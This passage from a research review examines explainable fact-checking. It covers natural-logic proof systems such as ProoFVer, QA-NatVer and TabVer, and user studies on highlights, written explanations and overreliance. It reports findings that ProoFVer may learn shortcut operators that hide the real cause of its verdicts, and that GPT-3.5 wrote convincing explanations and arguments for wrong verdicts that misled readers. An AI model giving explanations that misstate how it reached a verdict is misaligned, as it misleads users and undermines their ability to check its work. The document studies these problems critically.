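To compare the explanations themselves, Krishna and colleagues used the 300 claims whose human rationales they had recovered from edit logs. They turned each proof into a highlight by marking the evidence phrases that had a label other than equivalence. For CorefBERT and KGAT, they marked the words with the most attention. They ignored evidence words that also occurred in the claim.

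The average token F1 was 93.28 out of 100 for the proofs, 87.61 for CorefBERT and 86.42 for KGAT. For the film claim, the phrase in the proof, "National Board of Review", matched the human rationale exactly. For the claim that Southampton F.C. is a soccer team, the rationale was "football club", but the phrase in the proof was "is a professional association football club". Without "is" and "a", which occur in the claim, two of the four remaining words match, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

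The test was generous to the attention systems. For each claim, the researchers tried several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and kept the one that best matched the human rationale. This wouldn't be possible in real use, where the human rationale isn't available in advance. With a single fixed cut-off, the two attention systems would have scored the same or lower, so the 5.67-point gap probably understates ProoFVer's advantage over an ordinary attention display.

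But the test also favoured ProoFVer, because its training proofs came from the same kind of edit log as the test rationales. The logs identified the phrase each writer altered, and the researchers used this to decide where an operator such as alternation belonged. ProoFVer therefore learned from the writers' edits before the test measured how well its proofs found such edits in new claims. CorefBERT and KGAT had no comparable training. A fairer comparison would have given these attention systems the edit logs too, since Stacey and colleagues considerably raised the overlap between attention and human highlights by training on those highlights.

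The choice of test claims may also have helped the proofs, since every rationale was a single phrase. Proofs mark continuous phrases by design, while the largest attention weights can fall on words scattered across a sentence.

Most importantly, the test ignores the logical relation the proof assigns to each marked phrase, which is what distinguishes a proof from a highlight. Suppose ProoFVer had labelled "by the grave digger" and "National Board of Review" as forward entailment. The marked words would be the same and F1 would still be perfect, but the automaton would return "supported". The result shows that proofs can locate the words people changed, but not that the steps connecting those words resemble a person's reasoning.

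### Predicting the system's verdict

Krishna and colleagues tested whether the operators help readers by using forward prediction, in which people guess a system's output from its explanation. Each of the 15 subjects judged 24 claims, 12 with a proof and 12 with only the retrieved evidence, for a total of 360 judgements. The proofs used plain phrases in place of the operators, such as "Evidence span contradicts the claim span" for alternation and "Incomplete Evidence" for reverse entailment. The subjects did not know natural logic or the automaton's rules.

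| Verdict to predict | With the proof | With evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 91.67% | 73.33% |
| Refuted | 86.67% | 70.00% |
| Not enough information | 66.67% | 65.00% |
| All | 81.67% | 69.44% |

These percentages are consistent with 60 judgements in each of the first three rows, which would make the difference for "not enough information" a single correct answer. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the other two verdicts. The researchers report that many subjects filled gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge and so predicted "supported" or "refuted". For example, someone who reads that Prague Castle attracts 1.8 million visitors may well decide that it doesn't feed them, even if the proof describes "attracts" and "feeds" as unrelated.

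The subjects with proofs had two other advantages. They saw only the evidence sentences that the proof used, while the comparison judgements were made with all five retrieved sentences shown. Some of the improvement may have come from having less to read. The phrases also came close to stating the verdict, since a reader who is told that the evidence contradicts the claim hardly needs to understand the proof to predict "refuted".

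The experiment had no condition with highlights, so it shows that proofs helped more than plain evidence, but not that they helped more than attention highlights would have. All the subjects were researchers, doctoral students or data scientists, mostly in computing or linguistics, so the results may not hold for journalists or the public. A correct prediction shows only that the reader anticipated the system's verdict, which may have been wrong.

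### What faithfulness by construction covers

Krishna and colleagues call ProoFVer faithful by construction because the verdict depends only on the operators. Anyone can run the film proof through the automaton and get "refuted", or change a label and work out the new verdict. Nobody can do this with an attention highlight. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking. They count a technique as formal only if an independent tool could check its output, and they give the attention map as an example that fails this test. They also propose that the evidence should entail the justification.

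ProoFVer meets only part of that standard. A second program can check that the operators lead to the verdict, but not that they describe the phrases correctly. A neural network chooses the operators, and the proof does not show how. Because the network reads the whole claim and all the evidence before it writes the first label, it could in principle derive a verdict from the claim's wording and then write whatever operators produce it. The automaton would still follow the proof faithfully, but the proof would omit the real cause of the verdict.

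In *QA-NatVer*, Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023) found signs of this problem in ProoFVer's proofs. In 9,832 pairs, the claim phrase and the evidence phrase were identical, so the right operator was equivalence, but ProoFVer chose another one for 16.3% of them, usually independence. They suggest that it learned "shortcuts" to the correct verdict from its noisy training proofs. The automaton makes one such shortcut easy because a single independence label anywhere in a proof is enough for "not enough information", so a network can attach the label to the wrong pair and still return the right verdict.

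People who checked the operator labels also found many errors. Aly and colleagues took 20 claims for which ProoFVer and their own system, QA-NatVer, returned the same verdict. Three people assessed each of 114 operators from the two systems' proofs. They judged 63.4% of ProoFVer's operators correct, compared with 87.8% of QA-NatVer's. The sample was small, but ProoFVer did worse on operators even though its overall accuracy on FEVER verdicts was almost ten points higher. A system can therefore score well on verdicts, or on the overlap of marked words, and still have poor reasoning steps.

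### Negation, adverbs and dates

Three of ProoFVer's mistakes show how its proofs differ from ordinary reading. In one, the claim was that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy". The evidence describes it as a comedy drama, so the claim is false. ProoFVer split the claim before "nor" and labelled both halves as negations. The first negation moved the automaton from "supported" to "refuted", and the second moved it back to "supported".

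Each label is reasonable on its own, but the automaton combines them incorrectly. It treats the two negations as cancelling out, as they do in "it is not true that the series is not a comedy". In "neither … nor", each negation denies a different thing. A person reads the construction as a whole and doesn't make this mistake.

Another claim was that the song "Hot Right Now" is "mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh". According to the evidence, it is a single by DJ Fresh. ProoFVer labelled "is mistakenly attributed" as following from "is a single by", and returned "supported". It produced the same operators when the researchers removed "mistakenly" from the claim. The automaton worked properly, but the network did not account for "mistakenly", which reverses the claim's meaning.

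The last claim was that North Vietnam "existed from 1934 to 1940 and at no other time". According to the evidence, it existed from 1945 to 1976. ProoFVer compared the two start years, then the two end years, and labelled both pairs as alternation, meaning that one excludes the other. The first alternation moved the automaton to "refuted", and the second moved it to "not enough information". A second wrong date makes the claim more clearly false to a person, but the automaton treats two exclusions in a row as inconclusive. For example, "cat" excludes "dog", but "dog" excludes both "cat" and "bird", so a second exclusion may or may not lead back to "cat".

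The proofs are still useful as records of these errors. A developer can see that the second mistake is in one label and that the other two are in how the automaton combines labels. Highlighting "mistakenly attributed" and "is a single by" would show which words the system compared, but not that it had classified them as compatible.

### Asking a question for each operator

Aly and colleagues designed QA-NatVer to produce better operators from far less training data. A language model answers yes/no questions about each pair of phrases instead of writing a whole proof at once. The question for equivalence is whether one phrase is a paraphrase of the other, and the question for alternation is whether one excludes the other. If several answers are "yes", the system chooses the operator whose "yes" has the highest confidence. If none is, it chooses independence.

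QA-NatVer also tries longer phrases. Suppose a claim describes an author as "incapable of writing" and the evidence is "She also wrote four books." If the system splits the claim into "was incapable" and "of writing", neither part has a clear relation to the evidence phrase it is paired with. If it joins them, it can recognise a negation, which is closer to how a person would read the claim.

Trained on 32 annotated claims, QA-NatVer reached 64.0% accuracy on FEVER, or 70.3% with a larger language model. ProoFVer reached 36.2% with the same 32 claims and 78.5% with its full training data. QA-NatVer always labeled identical phrases as equivalent.

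Six people then tried to predict each system's verdict from its proofs, again with plain phrases in place of the operators. They were right 90% of the time with QA-NatVer and 76.9% with ProoFVer. They rated the plausibility of QA-NatVer's proofs at 4.61 out of 5 and ProoFVer's at 4.16. The study was small, using the same 20 claims as the check of operators, and it didn't test evidence alone or highlights. ProoFVer's proofs were rated highly even though the annotators judged only 63.4% of its operators correct. People can find a formal proof plausible even when many of its steps are wrong, just as they can with fluent prose.

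QA-NatVer's verdict also depends on a judgement that its proof doesn't show. The system builds many candidate proofs and scores each one partly on its operators and partly on how well its verdict agrees with the language model's direct judgement of the whole claim. The displayed proof does lead to the verdict, but the direct judgement helped select that proof. Removing the direct judgement lowered accuracy from 64.0% to 60.3%.

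### Proofs from a language model without proof training

*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) presents Zero-NatVer, a system that is not trained on proofs. It prompts a language model to split the claim, find matching evidence and answer ten differently worded questions for each operator. The paper compares this with asking the same model, Llama3-8B, directly for a verdict. The table gives each method's accuracy on claims about the climate, science and health, and on HoVer, whose claims require evidence from several places.

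| Method | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PUBHEALTH | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict from a proof | 51.12% | 58.33% | 70.01% | 60.27% |
| Verdict asked for directly | 58.58% | 57.00% | 78.18% | 57.00% |

The proofs lowered accuracy by almost three points on average. Strong and colleagues suggest that the direct results may be too high because the model could have seen some of the datasets in training. The model was also a small one from 2024, and a stronger one might shift this difference in either direction.

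Zero-NatVer again uses information that doesn't appear in the proof. One claim was that Dickens published *Oliver Twist* before *The Pickwick Papers*. The system pairs "was published before" with the two publication years, 1837 and 1836. That pair doesn't show which year belongs to which book, so the system can't choose the operator from it alone. It therefore asks the language model to explain each match in free text, which is not part of the proof, and searches the explanation for signs of support or refutation to narrow the choice of operators. The system presents its verdict as the result of logic, but this unconstrained explanation also influences it. When the researchers removed these signs, average accuracy fell by 6.78 points, more than when they removed any other component.

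### Extending proofs to tables

Natural logic compares meanings but can't add or count, which many claims require. *TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) added arithmetic. In one example, the claim is that Ortegal, a district in Spain, had three municipalities and a population larger than 12,000 in 2018. The table lists four municipalities with populations of 3,945, 1,126, 1,363 and 5,804. The system generates a question about each part of the claim, copies the relevant numbers from the table and calculates the answer. It then pairs "three municipalities" with a count of 4 and "larger than 12,000" with a sum of 12,238. The first pair is labeled alternation and the second forward entailment.

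The order of these pairs affects the verdict. If the population comes first, the automaton stays at "supported" and then moves to "refuted". If the municipalities come first, it moves to "refuted" and then to "not enough information", because its rules let a more general phrase reopen a refuted statement. To a person, the order of two independent facts makes no difference. To handle this, TabVer splits the claim into two simpler ones and refutes the whole if either part is refuted.

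With 64 training claims, TabVer was 71.4% accurate on the FEVEROUS claims that depend on tables, compared with 68.0% for the best system that gave a verdict without a proof. On a sample of 160 claims, TabVer used the right arithmetic operation 76% of the time.

Aly and Vlachos also compared proofs with database queries, another type of explanation that a computer can execute. For a claim that a company was a major stakeholder in Globe Telecom, one system's query left out Globe Telecom, so it could have confirmed the claim from a table about a different firm. A natural logic proof guards against this kind of omission because it has to account for every phrase of the claim, while highlights can leave any part unmarked.

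But a proof can account for every phrase without explaining every step. If the claim is "Some birds do not fly" and the evidence is "Not all birds fly", the most detailed correct proof labels "Some do not" and "Not all" as equivalent. A student who didn't already know that the two mean the same would learn nothing from the proof. Aly and Vlachos acknowledge that, for this reason, their proofs are not complete explanations. They measure verdicts and calculations in their experiments and leave it to future work to test how useful the proofs are to people making decisions.

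### Logical steps and human inferences

Even a proof with no errors may not match what people infer. Strictly speaking, someone who scored five goals has also scored two, but most people would call "She scored two goals" wrong. TabVer follows the ordinary reading and labels the relation between the two numbers as alternation. But in "Everybody who scored two goals received a bonus", people usually include those who scored five, so the relation has to change with the sentence. TabVer also learns that 99 goals can support "about a hundred goals". These adjustments make the proofs more human because the operators then depend on how people use language, which a network has to learn from examples.

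*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that logically valid steps can produce misleading conclusions. One such step adds an alternative to a true statement. The National Board of Review selected the film, so it follows logically that the Board or a grave digger selected it. A system that tests only whether the conclusion follows would return "supported". But a reader would probably take the sentence to mean that nobody knows which of them selected the film, and the evidence gives no reason to think so.

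The original film claim shows the reverse, because people judge it "refuted" even though strict logic doesn't justify that verdict. ProoFVer reaches the same verdict by labelling the pair as alternation, which it learned to do from claims that people had already judged this way.

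## What readers gain from highlights and from written explanations

Participants who tested ProoFVer's proofs had to predict the system's verdict. Someone reading a fact-check usually has to decide whether the claim is true and whether to believe the system. An explanation helps if it leads the reader to accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones. Several experiments have measured this for highlights or written explanations, and their results conflict on overreliance, which is when readers accept wrong verdicts.

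### How readers respond to highlighted words

In 2021, Sina Mohseni and colleagues gave people reviewing news stories an AI assistant that used attention to highlight words. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the explanations helped people understand how the assistant worked and adjust their trust to its limitations, but did not improve their performance. Mohseni and colleagues also found a mismatch between the explanations and reasoning that was meaningful to people.

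Such a mismatch can still be informative. If an assistant refutes the film claim and highlights "film" and "2007", the reader learns nothing about who chose those words but has a reason to doubt the assistant. This could explain why people's trust improved when their performance didn't.

Lim and Perrault (2023), in *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, tested whether the design of a highlight matters when the underlying scores stay the same. They asked 180 crowd workers in the United States to rate 12 political headlines, half of them true. Each headline appeared as a social media post with a verdict from an automated fact-checker. A control group of 30 saw only the verdict, while each of the other five groups of 30 also saw one kind of explanation.

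The researchers drew mock-ups of the explanations instead of running an explanation method. Three imitated the usual displays for LIME, SHAP and attention, and the influence shown for each word of the headline was the same across all three. The other two showed social media comments or excerpts from news articles, with colours showing whether each one supported the headline.

Participants rated each headline from 1 (false) to 4 (true). Lim and Perrault turned the ratings into agreement scores, in which calling a true headline "true" or a false one "false" earned 4 points, and calling them "somewhat true" or "somewhat false" earned 3. The average score was 3.24 in the control group, 3.49 with the SHAP display and 3.21 with the attention display. The SHAP average was significantly higher than the other two.

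Since the SHAP and attention displays contained the same word scores, the difference probably came from their design. Lim and Perrault point out that the LIME and SHAP displays showed whether each word counted towards "true" or "fake", while the attention display used a single colour. Showing which verdict a word supports seems to make a highlight more convincing. But the researchers scored agreement against the truth, so the fact-checker's verdicts appear to have been right every time. A display that made people accept every verdict, including wrong ones, would have done just as well in this test.

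Agreement also varied less among participants who saw LIME or SHAP explanations. The standard deviation was 0.57 in the control group, 0.39 with LIME and 0.44 with SHAP. Lim and Perrault take this as a sign that people relied on the explanations. Some of the drop in variation may come from the scale, because scores close to the maximum of 4 have little room to vary.

SHAP also scored significantly higher than the news excerpts, which averaged 3.31, but Lim and Perrault decline to conclude that graphical displays work better than textual ones. A SHAP chart contains only the headline's words, while a news excerpt adds information from elsewhere, so the two differ in content as well as form. Neither textual display was a written explanation in the usual sense, because both gave readers material to consider without explaining how it led to the verdict.

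None of the displays changed how willing people were to share the headlines. The averages ranged from 2.04 to 2.29 out of 5, compared with 2.28 in the control group. Schmitt and colleagues contrast this with a 2022 study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, which found that explanations made warnings on fake news more effective.

In their comments, some participants compared the highlights with their own reasons. One person in the attention group complained that the display "did not highlight some important keywords in the news". Of the 133 usable comments on all five displays, 52% were positive and 27% negative. People also disagreed about the same display, with one calling LIME's cluttered and another calling it simple.

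### Highlights and written explanations on the same articles

Schmitt and colleagues compared highlights with written explanations. They recruited 406 crowd workers and 27 journalists to judge eight news articles about the environment, crime and gender. Each participant rated how true an article was, then saw an AI system's rating and could change their own. One group saw only the AI's rating. Another also saw highlights in the article and a label for how hard it was to read. The third saw the AI's rating with a written explanation instead.

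The experiment used no AI system. The researchers set the ratings and marked the highlights themselves, using one colour for passages relevant to whether the article was true and another for emotional language. Human fact-checkers wrote the explanations. The experiment therefore tests what readers can do with good examples of each format, not whether either format reflects a model's reasoning.

Crowd workers were 73% accurate on their own and 82% accurate after seeing the AI's rating, which was better than the AI's own 75%. Journalists improved only from 88% to 89%. These figures combine all three versions of the system.

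Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations helped crowd workers the most and brought them close to the journalists' level. Their evidence is indirect. Journalists were significantly more accurate than crowd workers among participants who saw highlights (p = 0.02), but not among those who saw written explanations (p = 0.32). However, only nine journalists saw highlights and ten saw written explanations, and a test with so few people can easily miss a real difference. A direct comparison between the 140 crowd workers who saw highlights and the 132 who saw written explanations would have been more convincing.

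Crowd workers who saw either highlights or written explanations rated the system as more understandable, useful and trustworthy than those who saw neither. Written explanations scored slightly higher than highlights, but the difference was not significant.

Even a clear advantage for text would be hard to interpret, because the written explanations could include facts that a fact-checker had found elsewhere. Readers might benefit from those facts rather than from the format. Schmitt and colleagues also suggest that free text can close the gap that Mohseni and colleagues found between explanations and human reasoning. But people wrote the explanations that Schmitt and colleagues used, so these already reflected human reasoning.

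Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) also report on 406 participants in *Beyond Transparency*, but this is almost certainly the same experiment. Both papers describe 600 recruits and 167 exclusions, and several of their test statistics are identical. The later paper is more cautious, concluding that explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve accuracy. Median accuracy was highest with written explanations, but so was the variation between participants.

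The later paper also analyses what participants wrote in their own words. Of those who had seen no explanation, 20.3% asked for more information about how the AI reached its rating, compared with 10.0% of those who had seen highlights and 8.3% of those who had seen text, so both formats met some of the demand. When asked how they normally judge whether news is reliable, about 69% mentioned the source's reputation. The professional fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed also cared a great deal about sources. A written explanation could discuss whether an article's source is reliable, but highlights within the article can't show this.

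Two of the AI's eight ratings were wrong on purpose. It rated one true article as fake and one fake article as true. Schmitt and colleagues measured how far each participant moved towards the AI:

shift = (second rating − first rating) / (AI's rating − first rating)

A participant who first rated an article 30% true, saw the AI's rating of 80% and moved to 60% would have a shift of 0.6. The researchers counted values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1.

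Both groups moved less towards the AI's ratings on the two articles it got wrong, and the journalists moved much less than the crowd workers. Even so, both groups became less accurate on those articles after seeing the ratings. The researchers had chosen clearly true or clearly false articles to make the AI's errors easier to notice, so people might follow it further on articles that are harder to judge.

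Schmitt and colleagues write that written explanations led to overreliance, especially among crowd workers. But they break down their results for the wrong ratings by type of article and group of readers, not by version of the system. These results show that people sometimes followed a wrong rating, but not that written explanations made this more likely than highlights did.

### Wrong explanations from a language model

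Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations written by GPT-3.5. They used claims from FM2, the dataset built from a game, that required at least two sentences from Wikipedia to check. Eighty crowd workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them false.

One group saw only the claims. Another saw ten paragraphs that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia for each claim. A third saw GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation, both based on those paragraphs, and a fourth saw both the explanation and the paragraphs. The last group saw two explanations by GPT-3.5, one in support of the claim and one against it.

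On average, the explanations were as helpful as the paragraphs and much faster to use. People were 74% accurate with an explanation and 73% with the paragraphs, compared with 59% with the claim alone. They took about 1.0 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs.

The averages don't show how much people's accuracy differed between right and wrong explanations. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how accurate people were on those claims and on the rest.

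| What people saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than if they had seen only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they were not telling the two apart. Many found the explanations convincing, particularly when the explanations quoted from the paragraphs. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted the model.

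People who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One true claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 called the claim false, but wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers can catch a mistake like this by comparing the written reasons with the verdict, but that comparison won't reveal a false fact that fits the verdict.

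Adding the paragraphs to a wrong explanation raised accuracy only from 35% to 43%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.15). People who saw the paragraphs without an explanation did better, at 54%. Those who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the paragraphs.

Incomplete paragraphs explain only part of the problem. Si and colleagues' percentages imply that GPT-3.5 was wrong about 44 of the 200 claims and that the paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 32 of those. Readers may have had trouble finding it. They had to search ten paragraphs averaging 188 words, nearly 1,900 words in total, for the few sentences that contradicted a short, confident explanation.

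Showing readers arguments for and against the claim reduced overreliance, but it also made them less accurate where the single explanation was right. Accuracy fell from 87% to 73% in those cases and rose from 35% to 56% where the explanation was wrong. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers, with 2,326 wins. GPT-3.5's argument for the claim included the statement that he ranked third "according to the evidence from Wikipedia", while its argument against the claim included his correct rank, fifth. A reader who saw only the two arguments could not tell which one matched the evidence.

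In their comments, people most often said they decided by which side seemed stronger. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that models present both sides and let people decide. But a model can make a false argument plausible, so this proposal depends on readers being able to check the arguments.

These results come from 16 people per group and a model from 2023. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't mean the remaining ones are easier for people to notice.

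### Evidence that readers can open

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave all 208 crowd workers easy access to the evidence. Each worker assessed eight claims from the DRUID dataset. For each claim, they saw a verdict from the language model Qwen2.5-14B, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the evidence documents. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

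Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation. For 70 participants, the explanation used the CLUE method to describe the sources of the model's uncertainty. For 69, it justified the verdict. The other 69 saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty. The researchers lightly edited the model's text so that the explanations of each claim were similar in length and structure.

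One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The model classified this as false, with 31% certainty. The explanation of the verdict traced the claim to a misleading quotation. The original text said that a badly placed windmill might never repay the energy, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The explanation of uncertainty matched fragments of text, such as "expended to" in the evidence and "invested in building" in the claim. One participant found some of these explanations "very contradictory and confused".

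For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Based the decision partly on the evidence | 65% | 71% | 68% |
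| Based the decision partly on the explanation | 59% | 61% | 34% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's prediction (p = 0.164). Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations do not necessarily cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. But they designed the experiment to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. People used wrong predictions slightly more often when they saw an explanation of the verdict than when they saw none, and slightly less often when they saw an explanation of the uncertainty.

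The explanations did change how much evidence people opened. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers often seemed to need only an explanation, or an explanation and one document. Relying on the explanation saves time if it is accurate, but the reader then depends on the model's choice of what to mention.

Only three of the 208 people never opened a document. By contrast, in a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues cite, people answering questions with a language model clicked on its sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Opening a box on the same page takes less effort than following a link to another website. People may also have considered fact-checking more important than answering ordinary questions.

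Some participants used the documents to check the explanation. They noticed when the AI's verdict contradicted the evidence or its reasoning contained a fallacy, so they trusted it less. On average, people who trusted the AI less used the evidence more. The researchers measured trust after the task, so distrust may have led people to check the evidence, or finding the AI's errors that way may have caused the distrust.

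People can see the evidence and still judge it poorly. The researchers left out source names to avoid influencing participants, many of whom complained. Some tried to guess a source's quality from its language, format or use of statistics. A document with invented figures might therefore have seemed more reliable than an accurate one with no numbers.

### Why the results on overreliance differ

The experiments differed in how often the AI was wrong, what evidence people could see and what they had to decide.

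| Experiment | AI verdicts that were right | Evidence available | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Perrault | Apparently all | News excerpts for one group | How accurate the headline is |
| Schmitt and colleagues | 6 of 8 | The article and its source details | How true the article is |
| Si and colleagues | 78% | Ten paragraphs for two groups | Whether the claim is true or false |
| Warren and colleagues | Half | Two documents for everyone | Whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research |

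An experiment can detect overreliance only if the AI is sometimes wrong, which rules out Lim and Perrault's. The share of wrong verdicts also affects whether an explanation seems helpful overall. If r is the share of claims that the model gets right, Si and colleagues' results give these estimates of readers' accuracy:

with an explanation = 0.87r + 0.35(1 − r)

with the paragraphs = 0.79r + 0.54(1 − r)

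Readers would do equally well with the explanation and the paragraphs if the model were right about 70% of the time. They would do better with the paragraphs if it were less accurate than that, and with the explanation if it were more accurate. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, only a little above that point, which is why the two methods came out almost equal. With a model that was right 95% of the time, readers' estimated accuracy would be 84% with the explanation and 78% with the paragraphs, yet they would still accept about two-thirds of the model's mistakes. The calculation is rough because it assumes that a better model's mistakes would be as hard to spot as GPT-3.5's, but it shows how explanations can improve average accuracy and still cause overreliance.

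Visible evidence may also reduce overreliance, but neither Warren and colleagues' experiment nor Si and colleagues' settles this. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' experiment could open the evidence, so there was no comparison group that got the same explanations without it. Si and colleagues tested explanations with and without evidence paragraphs, and the paragraphs helped only slightly, if at all.

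Two documents are easier to check than ten paragraphs, which may explain some of the difference. Warren and colleagues also suggest that their explanations helped because they referred to specific parts of the evidence. Such references can't be enough on their own, because the explanations that Si and colleagues showed alongside the paragraphs also cited those paragraphs.

The decision people face also matters. Warren and colleagues first asked a few people to judge whether each claim was true or false, but they concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction, and limited people to five minutes per claim. The new question directed attention to the AI, but it also gave people a safe option when they were unsure.

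Si and colleagues' participants had to answer "true" or "false" even when they were unsure about a claim, and the explanation gave them an answer. They went along with wrong explanations 65% of the time, while Warren and colleagues' participants, who could decline to choose, went along with wrong predictions 32% to 39% of the time. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants might have accepted the wrong verdict if they had been forced to choose, so the gap doesn't mean that Si and colleagues' participants were twice as gullible. Warren and colleagues' participants were also cautious when the predictions were right, and declined to use about 27% of them.

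Warren and colleagues' participants also saw how certain the model was, and they used its prediction 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Si and colleagues' participants saw no certainty score, so they had no sign that an explanation was wrong unless the text itself contained one.
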